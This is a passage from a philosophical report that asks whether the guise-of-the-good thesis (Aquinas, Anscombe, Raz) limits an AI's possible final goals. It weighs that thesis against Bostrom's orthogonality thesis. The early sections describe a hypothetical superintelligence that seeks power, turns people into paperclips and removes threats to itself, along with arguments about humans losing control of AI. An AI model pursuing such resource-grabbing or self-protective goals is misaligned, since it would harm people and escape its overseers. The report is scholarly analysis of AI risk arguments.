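# The guise-of-the-good thesis and whether it limits an AI's final goals

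## What the thesis says and why it matters for AI goals

The guise-of-the-good thesis holds that an agent can will a thing only if the thing appears good to it in some way. The theologian Thomas Aquinas gave the principle a classic form in the thirteenth century. Suppose a philosopher at his desk notices that his eyes are tired, walks to the medicine cabinet, puts in some eye drops and goes back to work. He would explain this by saying that his eyes felt tired and drops seemed like a good idea. A brain scientist could trace the signals that moved his arm, and somebody else could describe how his parents brought him up to do what doctors say. Both accounts may be true, but they leave out his own explanation. Francesco Orsi takes this example from his own work on *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate. The thesis makes the general claim that what people do on purpose makes sense to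 them because they see something good in it.

The medieval schools' formula for the thesis was that we desire things only *sub ratione boni*, under the aspect of the good. In his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, Sergio Tenenbaum finds versions of it as far back as Plato, and notes that Kant thought the "old formula of the schools" certain, at least for willing under the guidance of reason. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who largely founded contemporary philosophy of action, both seem to have held some version. The best-known recent critics are Michael Stocker, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya.

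Hobbes, an older critic of the thesis, held that a person calls good whatever he happens to desire. If "good" meant only that, the thesis would be trivially true, because anything would appear good to whoever wanted it. Defenders need the stronger claim that an agent wants something because it appears good, and that claim could be false.

### What the thesis does and does not claim

Defenders disagree about which states of mind the thesis covers. Joseph Raz, one of its main modern defenders, applies it to intention, and through intention to action. Jennifer Hawkins defends it for desire alone, and Tenenbaum for desire and intention together. For example, a man whose eyes itch may want to rub them but never do it. If the thesis covers desire, rubbing them must appear good to him in some way. If it covers only intention and action, it doesn't apply to him unless he intends to rub them. For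 questions about AI, the version that matters is the one about willing and intentional action, since a goal that never moved a system to act would not be a concern.

The good that the agent sees can be slight, and it need not be moral. Orsi imagines reaching for a powerful antibiotic to relieve his eyes, preferring to ignore its side effects. This is imprudent, but the relief still counts in its favour, and the thesis requires only that the agent see some good in it. "Good" here covers many more specific notions, such as the pleasant, the useful, the beautiful, the morally right and the lesser evil. A burglar can satisfy the thesis by seeing the money as good in some way, even if he doesn't believe that burglary is right or wise on the whole.

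The thing also need not be good in reality. If the philosopher picks up the wrong bottle and puts an irritating saline solution in his eyes, nothing about the result is good, but what he did still had a point from his perspective. In *The Objects of the Will*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas writes that the will needs a thing "apprehended under the concept of the good", and he cites Aristotle's remark that an end is either a good or an apparent good. Conversely, if the drops really would help but the agent disregards that, their being good does not bring his action under the thesis.

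The guise-of-the-good thesis leaves open what anyone wants for its own sake, whereas psychological hedonism claims that each of us ultimately wants only our own pleasure. Aquinas compares the will to sight, which takes in whatever has colour. People who look at a tree and then at a bus are not looking for colour as something besides the tree and the bus.

According to the thesis, if an agent pursues something, that thing appears good to it in some respect. The converse, that an agent desires whatever appears good to it, is an additional claim. Some philosophers accept it because they hold that a desire simply is an appearance of the good, but Orsi points out that neither the basic thesis nor its scholastic formula requires it. For example, many people see something good in learning the cello but have no wish to do so.

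Defenders also mean the conditional to be necessarily true. They take it to describe what willing and acting are, as "water is H2O" describes what water is, and not just how most human beings behave. Some recent versions allow exceptions. The thesis bears on machines only because of this claim to necessity. We could learn very little about an artificial mind that was built differently from a fact about human psychology, but a truth about what it is to pursue anything would apply to every agent.

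### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In Aquinas's example, a sick man first wills to be healthy and only later, when he works out how to get well, wills to engage a physician. Health is his final goal, and the physician is good to him only as a means to it. Writers on AI call goals like engaging the physician instrumental goals.

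The best-known claim about the final goals of machines is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures the two as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not a richer notion of rationality that would include caring about the right things. An agent can therefore count as extremely intelligent even if its basic preferences are strange or irrational.

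Bostrom's examples are artificial minds whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe they can reach. The paperclip maximiser became the stock example, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to an earlier Bostrom paper from 2003. In the familiar version, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more intelligent than humans, turns all available matter into paperclips, including people. It does this without hating anybody, because almost any final goal gives an agent instrumental reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom notes that humans are certainly resources and might also be threats.

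The orthogonality thesis is weaker than its reputation suggests. It concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom allows some exceptions even there. A very simple system could not hold very complex goals, for instance, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine whatever goal one likes. The thesis also leaves open how probable any given goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes only that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

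Müller and Cannon (2022) identify two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. One is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point people lose control of it, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Showing that intelligence limits final goals would weaken this argument, but only if the limit ruled out morally bad goals. As the philosopher Leonard Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the argument needs only the claim that a superintelligence could have such goals, and the orthogonality thesis may well be stronger than that. For example, a proof that no mind could care about paperclips for their own sake would not rule out an AI that pursued conquest or revenge.

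Critics have attacked orthogonality on several grounds, and the dispute continues. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic on biological grounds, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This argument concerns how minds arise, so one could reply that engineers need not repeat evolution. An objection from the guise of the good would be stronger if it worked, because it would show that certain combinations of mind and goal are impossible, however the mind came about.

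An example shows why someone might expect the thesis to limit an AI's final goals. Suppose a man is asked why he is pumping water. If he answers that he wants it to flow another mile south, we would naturally ask what he wants that for. If he answers that children there have no clean water, we would stop asking. Tenenbaum uses this contrast to illustrate how the thesis restricts what an agent can intentionally pursue, and he remarks that without such restrictions it seems that any agent could pursue anything at all. Bostrom affirms something close to that unrestricted picture. A machine whose last answer is "so that there will be more paperclips" sounds a lot like the man who wants water further south and can say nothing more about it. Readers who notice the resemblance may suspect that Bostrom has described an agent that could not exist.

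### The argument for a limit

The two theses do not contradict each other as they stand, so the suspicion is not yet an argument. The guise-of-the-good thesis is about how a goal must look to the agent that has it, while the orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have at a given level of skill in reaching them. A paperclip maximiser that saw paperclips as good would satisfy both. An argument from Aquinas to a limit on an AI's final goals needs more premises and runs roughly as follows.

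1. Every agent pursues its goals, final goals included, as good in some respect.
2. Either (a) some goals cannot appear good to anyone in any respect, or (b) better understanding removes false appearances of good, and an agent's goals follow its understanding.
3. An advanced AI system is an agent in the sense that premise 1 requires.
4. Therefore there are final goals that no advanced AI system could have, if (a) is true, or that no such system could keep once it understood enough, if (b) is true.

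With (a) as the second premise, this is the exclusion argument, and with (b) it is the correction argument. The exclusion argument, if sound, rules out certain goals for every agent, whatever its intelligence. If those goals turned out to be few, Bostrom's "more or less" might allow for them. The correction argument makes an agent's goals depend on how much it understands, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

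Gonçalo Costa, who writes on the philosophy of Aquinas, states the correction argument unusually frankly in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*. He says the intellect judges what is good and the will follows, at least when passion does not interfere. He thinks films about murderous computers wrongly assume that the will sets its goals without reason, which only finds the means to them. He argues that a mind superior to ours would see more clearly than we do that exterminating humanity is evil, and so would never choose it. Müller and Cannon argue similarly without the theology, saying that people can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung replies that it might have this ability but no motive to use it.

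The premise about agency deserves more attention than it gets, and Costa's essay shows why. He holds that a machine can never have a genuine intellect, so his reassurance covers only a being he believes cannot exist, not the machines people actually build. If such a machine has no will in Aquinas's sense, a principle about the will cannot restrict what it does, however much damage it could do.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It argues that if describing an AI system in those terms is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system is such an agent. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, much as a bed's function comes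 from the people who make and use it. On that view, it is unclear whether the system itself pursues anything as good or only its makers do.

The report therefore examines each premise separately. The sections on Aquinas, on Anscombe, and on Raz and Tenenbaum present the case for premise 1 and explain what "appears good" means. The sections on Velleman, on Setiya, and on people who want what is bad test whether the premise is true. The exclusion argument then depends on whether any final goal is impossible to see as good, and the correction argument depends on whether greater intelligence would correct a mistaken goal. The report discusses the agency premise last, first considering what kind of agent the thesis needs and then the evidence from trained AI systems about goals and evaluation.

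## How Aquinas ties the will to what the intellect presents as good

The claim that nobody wants what is bad is much older than Aquinas. In Plato's *Meno* (77–78), Socrates asks Meno whether some people desire bad things. Meno says that some do, even knowing the things are bad. Socrates replies that people who expect a bad thing to benefit them have mistaken it for a good one. People who know a thing will harm them also know that harm makes a person miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. He concludes that nobody wants what is bad. The argument covers only what is bad for the person who wants it, and it assumes that everyone wants to be happy.

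Aristotle put the idea more generally in his remark about real and apparent goods, and Aquinas also quotes his statement that the good is what all things desire. According to *Kant and the "Old formula of the schools"* (2021), scholars commonly take the thesis to be the dominant view in the history of Western philosophy. Aquinas's own contribution was to derive the thesis from an account of goodness and of what it is to tend towards anything.

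### Goodness, form and inclination

In *The Summa Theologica* (the 1947 English edition), Aquinas writes that the essence of goodness is to be in some way desirable. He adds that a thing is desirable so far as it is perfect, meaning that it has what a thing of its kind ought to have. Its goodness therefore doesn't depend only on somebody wanting it. An eye that lacks sharp sight is bad, whatever anyone wants from it. He then argues that a thing is perfect only so far as it actually exists. Being and goodness are therefore the same in reality and differ only in idea, since calling a thing good adds that it is desirable. It follows that everything that exists is good to some extent, and that evil is always the lack of something.

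One objection is that some people would rather not exist. Aquinas considers the Gospel's line that it would have been better for Judas if he had never been born. He answers that non-existence is desirable only because it removes some evil, and that an evil is bad only because it deprives a person of something. So even this wish comes from wanting some kind of existence that the person cannot bear to lose.

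For Aquinas, an inclination (*appetitus*) is any tendency of a thing towards something. He holds that every form gives rise to an inclination, where a thing's form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. Fire's form, for example, makes it tend to rise and to set other things alight. A creature that can know things also takes in the forms of what it perceives or understands, so it can tend towards those things too.

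In *The will of the angels* (New Advent's online edition), Aquinas distinguishes three grades of inclination. Plants and lifeless bodies tend towards what is good for them without knowing anything. Animals have a sensory inclination towards particular things, such as something sweet. A creature with an intellect also grasps what goodness is, so it can want things in general because they are good. Aquinas calls this highest grade the will.

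Aquinas's example of the middle grade is a sheep that runs from a wolf. The sheep makes a kind of judgement that the wolf will hurt it, but nature has planted that judgement in it, so it seeks what is good for it without seeing it as good. A person can ask whether one thing or another is good, and can want things that the senses never pick up, such as knowledge or virtue. For Aquinas, only a creature with an intellect pursues anything under the aspect of the good in the full sense.

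In *The Objects of the Will*, Aquinas argues that a thing tends only towards what is like it and suits it. Since everything that exists is good to some extent, every inclination aims at some good. The will is an inclination, so it aims at the good.

Aquinas's qualification that the will's object need only be apprehended as good follows from the same account. Fire has its form in nature, so it tends towards a real good. The will follows a form that the mind has grasped, and the mind can be wrong about what it grasps. Aquinas therefore does not need to treat mistaken choices as exceptions, because the will depends on the understanding and goes wrong when the understanding does.

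This argument has little force for anyone who doubts its physics, and few people now believe that fire rises because of its form or that everything tends towards what resembles it. Even if the physics were right, the argument would show at most that whatever a will tends towards has some goodness in it, not that the agent wants it as good. To show that, Aquinas relies on his account of how mental powers differ.

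### Good as the will's formal object

A power's formal object is the aspect under which the power is directed at anything. Aquinas distinguishes powers by these aspects, not by the things themselves. Sight sees both black and white as coloured, so we don't need a separate power for each. A power that had white as its object just because it was white would be different from the power that sees black.

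The intellect and the will can be concerned with the same thing. A person can know what health is and also want it, but the intellect treats health as something to understand, while the will treats it as good. The intellect knows bad things as well as good ones, whereas the will tends only towards the good.

Aquinas considers an objection based on his own comparison of the will to sight. Sight takes in black as well as white, so the will should be able to pursue the bad as well as the good. Aquinas replies that the will does deal with both, but it desires the good and shuns the bad. He suggests a separate word for the shunning, *noluntas*, which his translators render as "nolition".

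This is why the principle is a necessary truth for Aquinas. If a movement in someone's mind were not directed at anything that seemed good, it would not be an act of will, just as nobody can see a thing that has no colour. A critic can accept this and still ask whether everything people do on purpose comes from such a power, a question that Aquinas's account of the will cannot settle by itself.

The principle excludes willing evil as evil, which means pursuing a thing only because it is bad. It permits willing an evil thing in which the agent sees some good. He may see that good because he is mistaken about the thing, or because passion makes something he would otherwise reject seem fitting, as anger can make an insult seem the right reply. If passion takes away his reason altogether, Aquinas compares him to an animal and says that he has no act of will, so the principle no longer applies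 to what he does. Aquinas also has an account of how someone who knows better can choose evil, and he believed that even some angels had sinned.

The principle allows opposite choices, since moving and resting, or speaking and keeping silent, can each seem good. Aquinas holds that a person can even want not to walk, although an absence is nothing and so might seem to have no goodness. He explains that the mind can treat an absence as if it were a thing, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that being without an evil counts as a good.

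### What the will cannot help wanting

Aquinas thinks everybody necessarily wants happiness, the will's final end. In *The Will*, another question of the *Summa*, he compares this to the way the intellect cannot help accepting first principles, the basic truths on which proofs depend. Nobody forces us to want happiness, and Aquinas says coercion is incompatible with willing. He has in mind the kind of necessity by which a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. We do not choose to want happiness, but we choose how to get it. When we will an end that can be reached in only one way, we must also will that way, so a man set on crossing the sea must will a ship.

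In *The manner in which the will is moved* (New Advent), Aquinas explains why we can want things as good without every good thing compelling us to want it. He separates the question of whether the will acts from the question of what it wants if it does. No object compels the will to act, not even happiness, because we can always refrain from thinking about the object. If the will does act, an object compels it only if that object is good from every point of view, which is true only of happiness. Every other good lacks something, so a person can attend to what it lacks and turn it down.

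Aquinas compares willing something that is good only in some respects to looking at an object that is coloured only in places. The eye might rest on a part without colour and so fail to see the object. In the same way, a well-paid job far from home looks good to a man thinking about the money, but not while he is thinking about his family. He can take it or refuse it, and either way he is following something that seems good to him.

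Aquinas holds that everyone necessarily wants happiness, but that people look for it in different places. He believes that true happiness is found in God alone, yet he denies that people in this life necessarily want God, because they don't yet see that the two are connected. In the same way, a student need not accept a theorem before following the proof.

Aquinas names a few specific things that human beings naturally want, such as existing, living and knowing the truth. He bases this list on human nature, on what suits the whole person, and not on the principle that we will things as good. A being with a different nature would presumably want some different things naturally.

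### Which comes first, the desire or the good

Aquinas accepts that the will can direct the intellect, as when someone decides to study, but he holds that some act of understanding must precede every act of will. A sick man wants health because he has already understood it to be good.

Hobbes reverses this order. Gorham's *Hobbes and evil* begins with the definition of "good" in *Leviathan*, on which the sick man calls health good because he wants it. Hobbes reasons that our bodies are always changing, so the same things do not always arouse the same desires even in one person, let alone in everybody. The words "good" and "evil" are therefore always relative to the person who uses them.

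This leaves much less room for an apparent good. Hobbes can say that a man is wrong about consequences, for example when he takes a medicine that makes him worse. But he cannot say that the man is wrong to think health good, or wrong about anything else he wants for its own sake, because wanting it makes it good for him.

Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes also denies that there is any greatest good or final aim "as is spoken of in the books of the old moral philosophers". He says that happiness in this life is not the rest of a satisfied mind, and that a person with no desires left could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. His view would undermine Aquinas's claim that we all necessarily want one final end, but not the principle that we want things as good, because a person could see some good in each thing he wanted without wanting them all for the sake of a single end.

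Aquinas has a reply to the reversal, since he thinks things are desirable because they are perfect, not because we desire them. But the reply depends on his view that each kind of thing has its own perfection, and Hobbes does not share that view. The Latin formula *sub ratione boni* does not settle the matter either. Kant points out in a footnote in *The Critique of Practical Reason* that it could mean that we represent a thing as good because we desire it, which is Hobbes's order of explanation, or that we desire it because we represent it as good, which is Aquinas's.

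Kant's main complaint is about a different ambiguity, in the word *bonum* itself. German has two words for it, *das Gute* for what reason judges good and *das Wohl* for a person's well-being or pleasant condition. Kant describes a Stoic who cried out during an attack of gout that he would never admit that pain was an evil. People might laugh, Kant says, but the Stoic was right, because the pain made his condition worse without making him a worse person. Surgery also feels bad, though the patient and everyone else judge it good. Kant therefore finds it very doubtful that we desire things only with a view to our well-being. He thinks the formula is certain only if *bonum* means *das Gute*.

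Carvalho (2023) shows why this mattered so much to Kant in *Between ‘Indubitably Certain’ and ‘Quite Detrimental’ to Philosophy*. Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook Kant used for his lectures on natural law, accepted the old formula and explained goodness by the rewards that God attaches to actions. If "good" means that, whatever we will, we will for the sake of pleasure. There could then be no moral law that binds people regardless of what they find pleasant, and Kant's ethics depends on such a law.

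On Carvalho's reading, Kant agrees with Hobbes that the will comes before the good. But by "will" Kant means the capacity to act on principles of reason, not whatever desire a person happens to have. A thing is good if such a principle supports it, and every rational being can recognise that support. Someone who wants to divide a line exactly in two ought to draw two intersecting arcs, and even someone with no interest in dividing lines can see why. Anyone can likewise see that a murderer's choice of an untraceable poison is good as a means, although the murder is wrong.

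Scholars disagree about how much of our conduct Kant's formula covers. Stefano Bacin thinks Kant applied it only to morally good actions, while Carvalho and Tenenbaum think he applied it to all action. Carvalho considers Anna, who wants to eat the best pizza in town. She uses reason to work out how to find it, so her means are good, but Kant writes that the pleasure a person seeks in such a case is "not a good but a welfare", which seems to support Bacin. Carvalho replies that, for Kant, an inclination can move a free agent only if she makes it part of a principle, such as always choosing what brings her pleasure, and that she then takes the principle to justify what she does. This is a strong claim, but without it Kant's formula would cover Anna's choice of restaurant and not her desire for pizza.

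## Anscombe on what makes a want intelligible

Aquinas's argument for the thesis rests on a theory of forms and inclinations that few people now hold. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) reaches a similar conclusion from the everyday questions we ask each other about what we are doing.

### The question "Why?"

If we ask a man why he knocked a cup off the table, he may say that something startled him. His answer gives only a cause, and he did not do it on purpose. Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a different sense of "Why?" applies. She sees that this definition could easily become circular, because if we say that this sense of "Why?" asks for a reason for acting, we then have to explain what a reason for acting is without relying on intention. So she identifies this sense by the answers people give.

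An agent can reject Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying that he did not know he was doing the thing. The question also does not apply if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. The agent accepts the question if he names something he hopes to bring about, or says that he killed a man because the man had killed his brother, or that he acted out of friendship. Anscombe distinguishes a motive like revenge from a mere cause like a fright because the motive involves ideas of good and harm. Her account therefore includes something evaluative well before she discusses wanting.

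An action can have many true descriptions, and the agent may know about only some of them. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, imagines a cook chopping vegetables on a board with soap left on it. The cook makes a salad on purpose and gets soap into it by accident, with the same movements of the knife.

Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. If we ask why, he says he is working the pump, and if we ask why he is doing that, he says he is refilling the water supply of a house. The water is poisoned, and he means to kill the people who live there because they belong to a government he wants to remove. Each answer describes the same action more broadly than the one before, and Millgram compares the descriptions to Russian dolls.

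The man also hopes that the new government will bring about a utopia. Millgram points out that this answer differs from the earlier ones. The man understands how pumping will poison the household, but he has no idea how their deaths would lead to a utopia, so he is only hoping for one, not bringing it about by pumping.

If someone wants a utopia, we can ask what he wants it for. If he says that people would have enough to eat and nobody would live in fear, it would be out of place to ask what he wants that for. Anscombe calls a description of what someone wants a desirability characterisation when it leaves no room for this further question.

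Anscombe does not say that every intentional action needs a reason, since "For no particular reason" is often a perfectly good answer to "Why?". In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin gives the example of a woman who brushes her fingers against a wall as she passes it. Anscombe argues only that this can't be the answer every time. If nobody ever had anything else to say, the question "Why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action.

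According to Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations*, Anscombe takes good to be the formal object only of wanting something for a reason. She also considers only wants that lead to action, not idle wishes. Her claim is therefore narrower than a thesis about everything people do on purpose. This may be partly why it is controversial whether she held the guise-of-the-good thesis at all, as Orsi notes in *The Guise of the Good*.

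### Mud, green books and radios

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. We would naturally keep looking for some point, perhaps that the mud is a symbol of something or that he enjoys the feel of it. But suppose he answers that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, so he need not say what is desirable about the mud. Anscombe calls this reply "fair nonsense". She uses the case to deny that "I want" makes sense with just any object.

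The mud may not be Anscombe's best example. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, notes that one could attribute its oddity to grammar, because the man names a thing without saying what he wants to do with it. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, asks whether the man wants someone to give him the mud, to own it, or just to have it within reach. Not knowing what he wants would explain why we can't see his reason for wanting it.

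Anscombe's other example avoids this problem. A man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. Asked why, he says "for no particular reason" or "I just thought I would". We know what he is doing, but we can't make sense of his answer. The same answer would satisfy us if he had rapped his knuckles on a gong in passing. Anscombe uses the case to show that "for no particular reason" is sometimes a good answer but does not always make sense. She means that we can't understand the man when he says these words, not that the rules of the language forbid them.

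Tenenbaum takes a third example from Warren Quinn, about a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or anything else that a working radio would give him. Quinn uses the example against the theory that a desire is only a disposition to act. If that theory were true, the man would have a desire to turn on radios, and the desire ought to make it rational for him to do so. Quinn argues that his disposition doesn't make it rational. *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* sets out the classic argument for the guise-of-the-good thesis, which is that desires can make actions rational, and we can explain this only if a desire presents its object in a favourable light.

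Quinn's example may show that the man has no good reason to turn on the radios. Tenenbaum makes the further and less obvious claim that turning them on would arguably not count as an intentional action. But the man could know what he is doing and could cross a crowded room to find the switch. Someone could grant Quinn that a bare disposition makes nothing rational and still think that the man turns on the radios on purpose.

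### What counts as a final answer

In §§37–40 of *Intention*, Anscombe says that if someone wants a thing, we can always ask him what for, or what is desirable about it, until he gives a desirability characterisation, which the man with the mud has failed to do. Gosling explains this with a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow. If we ask what he wants one for, he says that any farm like his could do with one. We may not know enough about farming to see why, but it would be absurd to ask what he wants something for when he could do with it.

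Anscombe's closest look at how such questions end uses a repellent example. Some Nazis are in a trap and will certainly be killed. One of them starts to set up a mortar to kill some Jewish children nearby, because "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews". Anscombe holds that this ends the questions, because he has told us what he sees in the act. Since no reader will agree with him, the example shows that an answer can be final without our approval. She thinks the man's reasoning is still open to attack, even though it contains no fallacy. We could tell him that killing children befits nobody, or that he ought to stop being a Nazi, but we would then be arguing with him rather than asking what he wants to kill them for.

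Even an appeal to pleasure doesn't always make a want intelligible. Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a pin for fun. To understand him, we would need some idea of what the fun was. If "I enjoy it" were always enough, the man with the mud could say it too, and the requirement would exclude nothing.

Anscombe sums up her view of the good as *bonum est multiplex*, or "good is multiform". A thing can be healthy without being pleasant, or fitting without being either. As Gosling explains her view, the word "good" is not itself a desirability characterisation. If I say that a thing is good to have, I imply that it is desirable in some way but don't say how.

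Anscombe also denies that any form of good compels us to want it. In Gosling's example, I may think lobster both tasty and indigestible and eat it anyway, acting on only one of the two characterisations. She similarly criticises an Aristotelian argument that everything we do serves a single final end. Every chain of reasons must stop somewhere, but the chains need not all stop at the same place. Her argument does not require Aquinas's view that everyone necessarily wants happiness. Because good takes many forms, she can even find one in the rebellion of Milton's Satan, who values the liberty of a will that does not submit.

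In §40 Anscombe compares how wanting relates to good with how judging relates to truth. If I judge that the shop is open, I take it to be true that it is open, but the shop may be shut. If I want a thing for a reason, I see it as good, but it may not be good. She points out that truth belongs to the judgement, whereas goodness belongs primarily to the thing wanted. We say that someone has a true idea of a kettle, but that he wants a good kettle, not that he wants a kettle well.

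### How far the agent can be wrong

Anscombe limits the mistakes people can make about what is good, although the comparison with truth suggests that they can make any mistake. She writes that the good which the agent "(perhaps falsely)" conceives the thing to have "must really be one of the many forms of good".

Bond (1981) explains this in *On Desiring the Desirable*. The thing a person wants can fail to be good only because it lacks the feature he thinks it has, since he can't be wrong that the feature is desirable. Suppose a woman buys a copper bracelet to cure her arthritis. She may be wrong that copper cures arthritis, but we understand her because relief from pain really is a good. Now suppose a man collects pebbles that weigh exactly 83 grams, and their weight is all he can say in their favor. He has made no mistake about the pebbles. If anything is wrong, it is that weighing 83 grams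 is not a way of being good.

Many defenders of the thesis would accept that the man could want his pebbles, as long as he really saw their weight as good. Orsi writes that other people's behaviour can make sense to us even if we don't share their conception of what is good. Kirwin allows that an agent may have confused ideas about what counts as good. On this reading, almost anything might look good to somebody. Anscombe's version excludes much more because it limits which features can serve as the good an agent sees in something, and this is why critics of arbitrary goals find it attractive.

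It is not obvious how the Nazi satisfies this requirement. If "befitting a Nazi" has to be a real form of good, Anscombe seems to have said something monstrous. It is more plausible that the real form of good is doing what befits one, and that the Nazi is wrong to think that murdering children is an example of it. This saves her claim, but it makes the claim depend heavily on how generally we describe the good. The pebble collector could likewise say that order and completeness are goods, and that his collection is an example of them. It would then be hard to find a want so strange that nobody could connect it to some recognized good, and the limit would rule out less than it first seemed to.

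Bond suggests a different worry in a footnote, where he wonders whether Anscombe has fallen into "the same confusion as Mill". Critics accuse John Stuart Mill of moving from what people do desire to what is worth desiring. The word "desirable" can mean that a thing is good, or only that somebody could desire it. If it has only the weaker meaning, the mud example shows that people can want only the things that people can want. A list of the forms of good would then be a list of what human beings tend to want, and showing that these things are good would take further argument.

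### Is there no want, or do we just not understand it?

Anscombe's examples show that we can't understand certain people. It takes another step to conclude that they don't want what they say they want, and the man with the green books makes that step look doubtful. He has climbed onto the roof and laid the books out carefully, and if we handed him a blue one he would presumably put it aside. It is hard to describe this without saying that he wants the green books up there.

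Platts offers a reason for taking the step. We talk about desires largely to explain what people do on purpose, and such an explanation should show what good the agent saw in his action. It doesn't help to say that the man put the books on the roof because he wanted them there. If a supposed desire can never explain an action in this way, we have no grounds for calling it a desire.

But Platts doesn't think we should reject a desire as soon as it puzzles us. He imagines an outsider who lives among people with strange customs, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on Sunday mornings. After a while the outsider feels moved to join in. Platts thinks the outsider sees the activity as desirable, even though he can't yet say what is good about it. Many of us are in this position with some of our own desires. For example, a man away from home might kiss a photograph of his wife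 before he goes to sleep and find it hard to say what the kiss is for.

Platts adds that trying to understand other people can change our own list of goods. We may find a human need we had overlooked, or discover that something we had always accepted as a good only seemed to be one. So our failure to understand somebody is some evidence that there is nothing to understand, but it is weak evidence if we haven't tried very hard. Platts still treats the man with the mud differently from the outsider, because other people can pick up a shared custom but not a want whose content is so obscure. This reason doesn't apply to the man with the green books, whose want is odd but perfectly clear.

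Gosling doubts that desirability characterisations have any special power to end our questions. Suppose I love lobster, but you persuade me that only healthy food is really enjoyable, so I ask for a nut cutlet because it is healthy. "Healthy" is supposed to be a final answer, yet you can ask what I want healthy food for, and I can truthfully say that I want it for the pleasure. The questions do end if I want the cutlet *just* because it is healthy, but then the word "just" is what ends them. If someone wants a thing just because it is an apple, it would be equally odd to ask him for a further reason.

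Gosling suspects that we accept some answers only because we are used to them. A man on holiday is looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He may never have thought about what he wants breakfast for. If we suggest that breakfast is enjoyable or keeps him going through the morning, he might agree, but neither thought sent him out. We can't say he is looking for no particular reason, since he is clearly reasoning from something he wants. Yet he had no desirability characterisation in mind, unless "breakfast" is one. If breakfast counts, so must lunch and tea, and soon almost anything will count.

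"What do you want that for?" can also mean several different things, as Gosling shows with a chess player who moves his knight. It may be a question about his purpose, which is to threaten the queen. A teacher may be asking whether the move fits into a strategy. Or the question may be about what attracts him to the move, since he may be a romantic who loves the way the knight leaps over a castle. Gosling thinks that an answer like "it's fun" does end our questions about what attracts the player, though it has no special power to end questions about his purpose or about how well he has thought the move out. But attraction is not what Anscombe needs, because a strong player may be attracted by the knight's leap and still not make the move, and people often pursue goals that don't attract them at the time.

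Gosling then imagines people who do everything either out of habit or to preserve life and extend knowledge, and who always put knowledge first. They reason carefully, have no words for attraction, and know they have no further purpose in preserving life. We might find them chilling, or want to call them machines, but Gosling says this is just abuse. He thinks the claim that intelligent beings can't have goals they "simply accept as goals" needs an argument. These people would consider life and knowledge good in the sense that they pursue them, and Gosling sees no need for them to have anything more in mind. Bernard Williams had a similar doubt. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, he held that getting from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step".

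Anscombe's defenders can reply that we understand Gosling's people so easily because of the goals he has given them. Almost anyone would count life, knowledge and the food in a breakfast as goods. His examples make it doubtful that an agent must have a thought about goodness in addition to his goal, but they don't show that any goal whatever could take the place of life and knowledge. To show that, he would have to describe people who organise their lives around getting green books onto roofs, and persuade us that they want this in the same sense that his own people want knowledge.

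## Raz, Tenenbaum and what it is for an end to appear good

Gosling and Williams doubted that an agent who has a goal must also think the goal good. Raz (2008), in *On The Guise of the Good*, argues that he must, and starts from three propositions:

1. People who act intentionally act for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons.
2. When we say what someone's intention was, we state the main features of the reason he acted for.
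3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.

Raz concludes that anyone who acts intentionally believes there is some good in what he is doing, and acts because of that belief. This is the content version of the thesis, since goodness is part of what the agent believes.

In support of the first proposition, Raz begins with Anscombe's point that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Knowledge alone is not enough, because a man who slips on ice may know that he is falling. An agent acts intentionally when he acts because of what he believes about the action, and this belief guides him until he has finished. Raz thinks that such an agent must approve of the action in some respect, and that approving of something means finding value in it. He compares intention to fear, which we can't identify by its feeling alone because a frightened person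 also thinks that he is in danger. Similarly, Raz holds that an intention consists partly of a belief that something about the action is attractive.

### Beliefs that the agent denies having

Some people who act intentionally would deny that they saw any good in what they did. Raz imagines a miner who votes against the closure of his colliery. Asked whether he hopes to keep it open, the miner says he has no hope, "Just principles". Raz replies that philosophers use "good" more broadly than the miner does, so that an action can have value because a sound principle requires it, even if it achieves nothing. The miner also need not have been thinking that his vote was good when he cast it. Raz's own example of a belief held in this way is that his mother was thirty when he was born, which he had not thought about for some twenty years.

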